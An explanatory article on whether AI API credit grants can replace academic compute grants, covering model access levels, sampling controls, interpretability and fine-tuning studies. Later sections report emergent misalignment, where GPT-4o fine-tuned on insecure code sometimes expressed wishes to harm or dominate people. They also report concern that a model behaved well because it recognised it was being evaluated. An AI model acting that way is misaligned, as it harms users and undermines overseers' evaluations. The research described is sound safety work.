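# Model API credit grants as a substitute for academic research compute

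## What an API credit grant gives a researcher

A model API credit grant is a sum of money that a researcher can spend only on queries to a company's AI models. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send inputs to a model on the provider's computers and receive outputs. The sum is often small and usually expires. For example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits that last twelve months. An older form of support, the compute grant, provides processors, or time on them, for running software of the researcher's choice. Because both grants pay for computation, a funder or an applicant might treat one as a replacement for the other, but whether a study can rely on credits depends mostly on this difference in what the researcher can run.

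### Queries, tokens and weights

Suppose a political scientist wants a model to sort 10,000 newspaper paragraphs by topic. Her program sends the first paragraph to the provider over the internet, along with an instruction, the name of the model and a key that identifies her account. The provider's software cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The provider sends the answer back with a count of the tokens the model received and produced. It charges for both, normally at a higher rate for the tokens produced, and deducts the charge from her credit. Her program repeats the process for each remaining paragraph.

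The model itself stays on the provider's servers. It consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into probabilities. A large model has billions of them. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, keep and run the model. These are called open-weight models, and well-known families include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If the developer doesn't release the weights, the model is closed, and outsiders can only query it. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

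Researchers use both closed and open-weight models heavily. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model from one of those three companies and 53.6% used an open-weight model, with many using both. Open-weight models are less open than they may seem because, as *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) points out, many developers publish the weights but not the training data.

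Researchers also need hardware to run open-weight models. Qwen-8B, a small model with eight billion weights, needs about 8 GB of memory just to load at one byte per weight, which a good laptop can handle. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte at two bytes per weight, and *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that it must therefore be spread over many processors in several machines.

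The provider of a closed model may revise it without changing its name, so many providers also offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they say they will not alter. For example, "GPT-4o" is a product name and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a snapshot. Two laboratories that have downloaded an open-weight model can compare their files to confirm that they have the same one, but laboratories using a snapshot have to trust the provider that it has not changed.

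### Credits and compute compared

| | API credit grant | Compute grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher holds | A balance on an account | Processor hours, or the machines |
| What they can change | The input, and whatever settings the provider exposes | The code, the training data and the weights of any model they can obtain |
| What remains when the grant ends | Saved inputs and outputs | Saved outputs, code and weights, and the hardware if the grant bought it |
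| Who decides which model runs | The provider sets the list and can shorten it; the researcher picks from it | The researcher, among models whose weights are available and fit in memory |

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on chosen data, is a partial exception to the second row. Where a provider offers it through the API, a researcher can change a closed model's behaviour, but the altered weights stay on the provider's computers.

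A compute grant of any size will not run a closed model, because nobody outside the company has the weights. It also leaves the researcher with a good deal of work. Shared computing centres allocate machines, but researchers must load and store the weights and write the engineering code themselves, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe. Groups that run their own machines have even more to do. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes graduate students acting as system administrators for their groups' clusters, dealing with failed machines and upgrading software libraries. With an API, the provider's staff do all of this work.

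### Why credits came to stand in for compute

The usual explanation is that universities are short of processors, and the evidence for this is decent, if a little old. Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget at all for renting processors from a cloud company. (Owning is cheaper. A machine with eight A100s, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, cost less than $200,000, against roughly $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years.)

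Fifty people who answered a call on Twitter and Slack are a small sample, but larger counts give similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models, though only about one paper in six gave a number. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers three leading NLP conferences. Among the 2025 papers that stated a count, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and only 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper's largest set-up had a theoretical speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, about the same as four A100s. Some of these papers have industry authors, who tend to report more hardware, so the purely academic figure is probably lower.

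Public programmes fill part of the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But access is uneven. Researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

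Training a leading model takes far more compute. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million GPU-hours on H100s (the GPU generation after the A100) and cost $490 million. A group with four H100s running day and night would need about 7,000 years to supply those hours. The estimate rests on vague public statements by xAI and could be well off, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters here. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for 2026-class models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, partly on a consultancy's figures, with projections of one to three billion for late 2027.

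Even these sums understate the gap, because a developer runs many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI found that the final run used less than half of the research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending. As these costs would suggest, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. API access was the most common form of release that year, used for 45 of 95 models.

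Special access for academics is about as old as the commercial API. OpenAI launched its API in 2020, and VentureBeat's launch report mentioned an academic access programme through which outside researchers studied possible misuse. Other users had to join a waiting list until November 2021. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that developers in supported countries could then sign up and start immediately. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes later initiatives by the NSF and the US Department of Energy that let researchers access companies' APIs directly through their grants.

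### The arguments for and against substitution

By the arithmetic above, no university could train a model of this class, so most academics can study one only by querying it. A small sum can pay for a large study. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how 25 models from seven companies behave in strategic situations. Its 51,906 trials cost $1,950, about a tenth of the price of a single A100 in 2024. The same money should also buy more each year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

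A student who already has API credit can also get first results the same day, whereas one academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported waiting up to two or three days just for GPUs to come free. Getting the credit takes longer, because OpenAI reviews applications only once a quarter.

There is some evidence that APIs spread access more widely than hardware does. Dong and colleagues found that, across countries, the use of closed models was less strongly correlated with national wealth than the use of open-weight models or of language models that preceded ChatGPT. They consider this consistent with the fact that a paid API needs no local investment in processors, though the finding is only a correlation. Price remains an obstacle, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes API charges as potentially prohibitive for students and individual researchers. Credits address that obstacle,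 but they don't help a researcher in a country where the provider offers no service.

Research done without much hardware can still be influential. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84–90% of total capability but 27–32% of citations. The study measured hardware, not credits, so it supports the case for credits only indirectly.

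The main objection to API credits is that they give researchers a model's outputs but not the model itself, which Gil and Jha's report says limits the research this access can support. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial APIs do not expose activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input, so nobody outside the company can use these values to investigate how the model arrived at its answer.

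Model providers don't have to document their models or tell users when they change them, whereas the observatories where many astronomers do good work on borrowed telescopes normally do both for their instruments. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that about a hundred papers had used. The essay *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* argued at the time that such models had become research infrastructure under private control. The problem has grown as the literature has grown. Dong and colleagues found that by June 2026, 34.3% of the papers that used a closed model from the three big providers had relied on at least one that its provider had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, the providers had shut down every closed model of theirs that the paper used.

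The provider also has some control over what researchers can study. Safety filters block some queries in chemistry, biology and nuclear science, and Dong and colleagues warn that they can block legitimate work as well as dangerous work. They also found that 95% of the papers that used a closed model used OpenAI models, so much of what those papers report about "language models" may be true only of one company's products.

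Neither case settles the matter, partly because each compares credits with something different. The comparison with a $490 million training run makes credits look too good, since no ordinary compute grant ever offered a university that much compute. An ordinary grant lets a researcher run a smaller open-weight model on a few GPUs, and inspect, alter and keep it. An applicant who takes credits instead gives this up. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70–80% of respondents used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running trained models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. An API can handle running models and some of the fine-tuning, but little of the rest. Credits seem to let academics do things they could not do before, but to replace, at best, only part of what they were already using their own hardware for.

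### The decisions a researcher faces

Whether API credits are useful depends on the study. The researcher first has to decide whether a model's outputs alone can answer the question. If the work needs the weights or a training run, no amount of credit will be enough. This decision comes before budgeting because a mistake would waste the work that follows. If outputs are enough, the researcher can estimate how many tokens the study will use and what they will cost, including failed runs. They need this estimate to decide which grant is worth applying for and whether its conditions and expiry date suit the work.

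The researcher has to consider the provider's timetable when choosing a model, because a provider that withdraws a model halfway through a study, or during peer review, can leave results that nobody can extend. The researcher also has to decide what to record before the first query, because some of the details another team would need cannot be recovered later. Credits do not cover needs such as processors, staff time or longer access to an old model, so the researcher has to work out whether to ask the university, the funder or the provider for them.

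## Which research questions can be answered by querying a model

Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot often drops a correct answer when the user disputes it. Credits can pay for a whole study of how often this happens. Her program sends the model a few thousand questions, objects to each correct answer and counts the answers that change. Credits may help very little if she wants to know why it happens. Both questions concern the same behaviour of the same model, so she has to judge whether a study can run on credits by the exact claim she hopes to make, because the topic is a poor guide.

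### Five kinds of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides the ways researchers work with a language model into five kinds. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to the disputed answers.

| Kind of access | What the researcher does | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sends inputs and collects outputs, sometimes with log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens) | How often does the model abandon a correct answer, and after which objections? |
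| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen data | Does training on conversations in which the assistant holds firm reduce the effect? |
| Inspecting | Reads the weights, activations or other internal values | Do the activations still encode the correct answer while the model gives in? |
| Modifying | Changes those values while the model runs | Does the correct answer come back if she switches off one part of the model? |
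| Information about the model | Learns about its training and design, or compares related models | Did the training data reward agreement with the user? |

API credits pay for sampling, and for fine-tuning where the provider offers it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sell the next two kinds through their APIs when Bucknall and Trager checked in August 2023. Most of the last kind takes no computation, so a larger grant doesn't help if a company keeps the contents of its training data secret.

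Providers usually sell models of several sizes, so a researcher can use credits to compare them, but she may not know what else differs between them. Bucknall and Trager quote a 2023 study whose authors declined to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because they couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference, or even whether the two had started from the same base model.

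### Which fields needed which access

Bucknall and Trager collected papers in April 2023 to find out what kinds of model access safety researchers had used. They started with work published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and added relevant papers that cited it, for a total of 66. They recorded the model access each paper relied on and also interviewed 12 researchers.

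Only six of the 66 papers relied entirely on an API. In 32, the researchers or their employer had built the model, 22 used models that anyone could download, and the other six mixed these routes. Five of the API-only papers were among the 15 on evaluation, which tests what models can do and how safely they behave, and one was among the seven on robustness, which concerns attacks and unfamiliar inputs. None of the 19 papers on alignment (getting models to behave as people want) or the 25 on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) used only an API. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, and the interpretability papers relied most on inspecting and modifying models.

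In interviews, one researcher saw plenty of easy work left in testing models purely through inputs and outputs. A doctoral student working on evaluation methods said cost was a barrier, especially for statistically significant results: "unless [OpenAI] have given you credits, it can get pretty expensive". That is a fairly direct argument for credit grants. But seven interviewees, all academics, said access had decided which projects they took on, and credits would not have helped with several of those projects. One interviewee, for example, could not study how models respond to fine-tuning without a practical way to fine-tune them.

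Seven of the 12 interviewees also brought up abilities that large models have and small ones lack. One gave the example of telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation using *x* and *y*. GPT-4 did this easily, while the open models of the time struggled. The interviewee doubted that it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could not do the task. The ability was therefore best observed in GPT-4, a closed model whose mechanism nobody outside OpenAI could investigate.

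The differences between fields are probably more reliable than the totals. Thirty of the papers came from the search of AI organisations' own publications, and staff there could use their employers' models, so the sample understates how much academics rely on APIs. Five of the 18 purely academic papers relied exclusively on an API. Bucknall and Trager also left out work that belonged more to the social or political sciences, where researchers often need only to query a model. Dong and colleagues' much larger count of NLP papers is a better guide to the scale of research on closed models today.

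### What outside safety evaluators get

A more recent scheme deals with a narrower problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, ask what outside evaluators need in order to judge whether a new model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Their three access levels combine access to the model with information about it and time to test it:

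- **Access Level 1** is black-box. Evaluators query the model and see its outputs, but they also get its unedited reasoning, versions from different points in training, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the option of turning safety filters off. The developer gives them limited information and at least 20 business days.
- **Access Level 2** is grey-box. It adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning without filters, and more detail about the developer's own tests.
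- **Access Level 3** is white-box. It adds full access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide changes to the weights in training), details of the training data, and more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they accept that others may read the code differently. They found no case of outside evaluators trying Level 3 on a closed model.

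A researcher with ordinary API credits doesn't have even Level 1 access. She gets the released product with its filters on. Charnock and colleagues warn that these safeguards can hide what a model is capable of, and that rate limits can keep samples too small. The filtered version is the right one to test if she is studying how the product responds to the public. But she has a serious problem if she wants to show that a model is incapable of something dangerous, because she can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do without its safeguards.

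### What a query returns in 2026

All the main APIs return the model's answer, but they differ in what else they return and in how much a researcher can control how each token is chosen. In August 2023, Bucknall and Trager found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users adjust how tokens are chosen. Of the three, only OpenAI also returned log-probabilities for up to five of the most likely next tokens.

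The best-known setting is temperature. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20% at *T* = 1, "yes" rises to 94% at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 67% at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks "yes" almost every time, so many researchers have used a temperature of zero to make their results more repeatable. Two related settings discard unlikely tokens before the choice. The top_k setting keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

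This is now mostly impossible with the strongest models. They write out some reasoning before they answer, and their providers have locked or removed the related settings.

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
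| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | None in the documented examples | Developers should leave them out |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not with certainty | Google Cloud documents an option; check that the model supports it | Ignored |

The OpenAI rows follow OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove these settings from any request that uses reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that this model returns only text and that users cannot fine-tune it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives similar instructions on sampling. It also rules out prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, says that temperature must be 1.0 or left unset and that top_p must be at least 0.99. Users of GPT-6 Astra and Claude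 Fable 5.2 can still choose one of five effort levels, which affect how much the model reasons.

An API that rejects a setting at least alerts the researcher. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can accept settings such as temperature and then ignore them, according to a blog post by the software developer Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. A team could then report in good faith that it ran an experiment at a temperature of zero when it had not. Even when a researcher fixes the seed, the number that starts the random choice, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to return the same response each time.

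The loss of log-probabilities makes some studies more expensive. If a model answers "yes" or "no" straight away, one query with log-probabilities can show, for example, that "yes" has a probability of 80%. Without them, the researcher has to repeat the query and count the answers, and after 100 repetitions her estimate still has a standard error of four percentage points. If the model reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on what it has just written, so a log-probability would describe only that run and she would have to repeat the query anyway. She could switch to GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but her result would then be about a less capable model than Astra.

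Researchers also see less of a model's reasoning than they once did. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting now returns the original text. Users get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, nothing. The model may refuse a request to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. Google also returns only summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. If the researcher in the opening example finds no sign in the summary that Claude noticed the user was wrong, the model may not have noticed, or the summary may have left it out.

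### Studies that can run on outputs alone

Credits work best when someone can check the output without knowing anything about the model. If a model writes a formal proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, the theorem is true. Similarly, a chemist can ask a model for candidate compounds, then make and test them. But a mathematician who also wants to claim that the model found the proof by itself would need to know what was in its training data, which may have contained something close to the proof and which outsiders cannot search.

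Labelling text is nearly as straightforward, as long as people label some of it too. The political scientist with 10,000 newspaper paragraphs could draw 400 at random and sort them by hand, which mainly takes time. If the model's labels match hers on 360, its accuracy on the full set is about 90%, give or take three percentage points. She doesn't need to know how the model assigns labels, but she does need to check where the errors fall, because if most of them come from one newspaper, a comparison between newspapers may show a difference that isn't there.

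Experiments on how models behave in social situations also need only queries. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a 2026 study of strategic games, used roughly 2,000 trials per model to compare different companies' models under the same rules, which did not require the companies' help. The results describe how these models play these games. Using a model as a stand-in for human subjects would also require data from people in the same situation, which further queries cannot supply.

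Safety evaluation relies heavily on queries even when evaluators have special access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. They think evaluators with so little time can often find only obvious weaknesses. A credit holder can test a released model for much longer, although she has to use the filtered version. Finding a prompt that gets past the safeguards shows that they have a weakness, but she learns much less if she finds none, because another researcher may try something she didn't think of.

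### How far behavioural evidence goes

Repeated queries can establish that a model does something, how often, and under which prompts. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, so after 300 such trials the rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a product that handles a million conversations would show the behaviour in about 10,000 of them.

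It also matters how the researcher spends her queries. Say she asks *n* different questions, *k* times each, and averages the results. The variance of that average is

(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

where *B* is the variation in the true rate from one question to the next and *W* is the random variation between repeated answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only *W*. Suppose the model gives in 30% of the time overall, with *B* = 0.09 and *W* = 0.12. If she spends 1,000 queries on 100 questions asked ten times each, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If she spends them on 1,000 different questions, it is 1.4. The better figure still applies only to the kind of question she drew from. It says nothing about, for instance, medical questions if her set contained none.

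Untested behaviour is harder to predict from test results when the model may recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in Apollo's evaluation, but Charnock and colleagues note Apollo's concern that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the evaluation. More queries of the same kind would not resolve this, since the model might recognise those too. Making the tests more realistic helps, but evaluators may not be able to tell from the outputs alone whether the tests are realistic enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer's full internal reports and transcripts, which API credits don't provide, could help evaluators interpret such results.

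A model's outputs can show what in the input causes a behavior. For example, a researcher can have the user disagree with the model in every conversation and claim to be an expert in a randomly chosen half. If the model gives in more often to the supposed experts, the claim of expertise caused the difference. Many social scientists would be content with this causal evidence, but it does not show what in the model's training or internal workings makes it respond that way.

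Researchers can easily slip from describing a model's behaviour to explaining it, as an episode described by Bucknall and Trager shows. In 2022 a writer using the name janus published an essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about odd behaviour in an OpenAI model. Its explanations assumed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. After publication, janus heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained this model that way, which no experiment on its outputs had revealed. This invalidated the explanations that relied on the assumption, but not the observations.

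Queries can sometimes reveal something about a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used log-probabilities to recover details of a model's architecture. The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only *h* independent ways, so someone who collects enough of them can work out *h*. This reveals the model's width but doesn't explain why the model gives in to a user. Charnock and colleagues count this kind of recovery among the security risks of deeper access, and it may be one reason providers are wary of returning log-probabilities.

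A study that has only API credits cannot test an explanation of a model's behaviour that depends on the model's internal workings. Even with access to the weights, it might fail to explain the behaviour. The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 regarded interpretability as an immature field, and one was fairly confident that none of its methods could yet support firm conclusions about safety.

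## Research that needs the weights or a training run

A language model computes its answer in layers, each of which transforms the activations from the layer before it. Interpretability researchers want to know what those activations represent and which of them the answer depends on. Other researchers study how training produced the weights. API credits can pay for parts of both kinds of work, but usually not for the central experiment.

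### One interpretability experiment, step by step

In activation patching, a common interpretability method, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. The model completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". To test whether the activations at "Louvre" already carry the information behind that answer early in the computation, the researcher also runs a sentence about the Colosseum. She takes the activations at the last token of "Colosseum" after the sixth layer and uses them to replace those at the last token of "Louvre". The model now completes the unchanged Louvre sentence with "Rome".

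| Step | Can an API user do it? |
|---|---|
| Send both sentences and collect the answers | Yes |
| Read the activations at "Colosseum" after the sixth layer | No |
| Write them over the activations at "Louvre" | No |
| Run the other 26 layers on the altered values | No |
| Compare the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" | Only in unaltered runs, and only if the API returns log-probabilities |

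The last step is there because a patch can move the model a long way without changing its top answer. Let *L* be the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" in the Louvre run, *C* the same difference in the Colosseum run, and *P* the difference after patching. The effect of the patch is

*E* = (*P* − *L*) / (*C* − *L*)

If *L* is −6, *C* is +6 and *P* is +3, then *E* is 0.75, which means the patch has moved the model three quarters of the way from one answer to the other. Repeating this at every layer and at, say, ten tokens takes 320 patched runs and shows where the information is at each stage. A real study would use many pairs of sentences, because one pair is weak evidence about landmarks in general.

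Prompting a closed model can't show her which changes in its activations mattered. If she tells it to imagine that the Louvre has moved to Rome, it will probably answer "Rome", but the new words can change the activations at every later token and in every layer. She could also ask the model how it arrived at "Paris", but its explanation is another output and may not match the computation. Two models could answer every possible query identically and still compute their answers in different ways, so a researcher who sees only the answers couldn't tell them apart.

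OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* nevertheless lists interpretability as an area of interest, including the question of how models work "mechanistically". Its credits apply only to the company's publicly available models, and the API doesn't expose their activations, so the credits can't pay for a study of the internal workings of GPT-6 Astra. They are better suited to some other questions under the same heading, such as whether researchers can predict surprising behaviour. An applicant could also study the internals of an open-weight model and use the credits to have a closed model grade the open-weight model's answers.

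### What training studies need

A researcher might think a chatbot gives in to users because its training data contained too many conversations in which an assistant apologised and backed down. To test this directly, she would train two copies of a model from the same starting weights, leaving those conversations out of one copy's data and keeping everything else the same, then repeat the experiment with several random seeds. With only API access, she could question the finished models and count how often each gives in, but she couldn't see the provider's data, remove anything from it or start the training run.

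To find out when during training the behaviour appears, she would need checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save as training goes on. Providers normally sell access only to the finished model.

Studies of scale also require each model's size, which a provider may not publish. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) related a side effect of fine-tuning to model size across 13 models. For GPT-4o, they had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion weights.

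Comparing a model before and after a training stage requires both versions. The version that precedes training as an assistant is the base model, and base models have nearly disappeared from commercial APIs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and davinci-002, the last base models on the company's list.

Downloading a finished open-weight model solves only some of these problems, because many developers don't release their training data and intermediate checkpoints. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a suite of open models for research on training and scale. It includes checkpoints from throughout training, but its models are small by current standards.

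### Fine-tuning through an API: emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning through an API falls between querying a model and training one. The researcher uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and gives her a name she can use to query the copy. Because she chooses the data, she can run a training experiment on a closed model, but only starting from where the provider's own training stopped.

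The best-known experiment of this kind is in Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm or dominate people, which the training examples never mentioned. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate was about 20% on eight questions that the team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how common the effect was, but it is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on code.

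*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Neither fine-tuning nor insecure code was therefore enough on its own to cause the effect, which depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code. The experiments required only uploading files and querying models, so credits could have paid for them.

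OpenAI's own staff could look inside GPT-4o to find out why the effect happens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active "features" from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They measured how strongly each feature was active on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They then added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and identified the ten with the strongest influence.

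One of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Outsiders with API access could not have found this feature, though they could have repeated the fine-tuning and counted the misaligned answers. They could also have made one of the paper's most practical discoveries, that further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

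Even fine-tuning is partly hidden from an API user. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights, but OpenAI's service lets users set only a multiplier on its default rate. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, could therefore specify their learning rate only as twice the default.

Losing access to checkpoints is a bigger problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned open-weight models, they saved a checkpoint every five steps and found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's service gave them no checkpoints, so they couldn't look for the same pattern in GPT-4o. They could only run the training again at 3% of the default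 learning rate and compare the finished models. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment, which is useful to know, but the comparison didn't show when the misalignment had appeared.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

New grant holders can no longer run fine-tuning experiments on OpenAI's models. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and can query their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

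OpenAI's public fine-tuning service already lacked the company's best models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it was the largest model the service could fine-tune. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) had to leave GPT-5 out of its fine-tuning comparison because the service could not fine-tune it.

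That study did fine-tune Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's platform, so OpenAI was not the only company to offer fine-tuning of a closed model. But the platforms are not interchangeable. Gemini learned poorly from five passes through the training examples, the number used for the other three models, so the team raised it to 30. Anyone whose proposal depends on fine-tuning should check which exact models a provider will tune, and whether a new account qualifies, before asking for credits.

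### Running an open model on rented processors

The most flexible substitute is to run an open-weight model on rented or borrowed processors. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB of memory, so it needs at least two 80 GB data-centre GPUs. The largest models have to be split across machines, and the experiment code must also handle that split.

Training needs more memory than running a model does, but LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the difference. It leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains a small correction to it:

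*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the correction is the product of *B*, which has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, which has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *α* sets its size. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 32, a researcher trains about 262,000 numbers for that matrix, where full training would change 16.8 million. The original weights still have to fit in memory. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA with *r* = 32 for their open models.

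The software is no longer much of an obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries for reading and changing activations, and each patched a batch of 32 sentences in Llama 3.1 8B in about a third of a second. Newer tools include interp-engine, which the interpretability platform Neuronpedia built for its own services and then released for free (Lin, *Introducing*, 2026).

The models can also be recent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used the newest suitable release from each of four open model families as of September 2026, including a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August.

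### Remote access to a model's internals

A researcher without enough GPUs can send her experiment to a model that someone else hosts. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with NSF funding, keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets many people share them. Its users write experiments with NNsight, a free software library.

In the Louvre example, she writes ordinary Python code that says which activations to copy and where to put them. NNsight records these operations as a graph to run later, using an outline of the model that contains the shapes of its parts but none of the weights. When she asks for remote execution, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which queues it for the right model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each part receives the whole graph. The server makes her changes while the model runs and returns only the values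 she asked to save. The changes apply only to her request, so the model is unchanged for the next user.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed this against running the same models on a dedicated machine:

| | Dedicated machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, loading the model | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one patching run | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, loading the model | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
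| Llama 3.1 70B, one patching run | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

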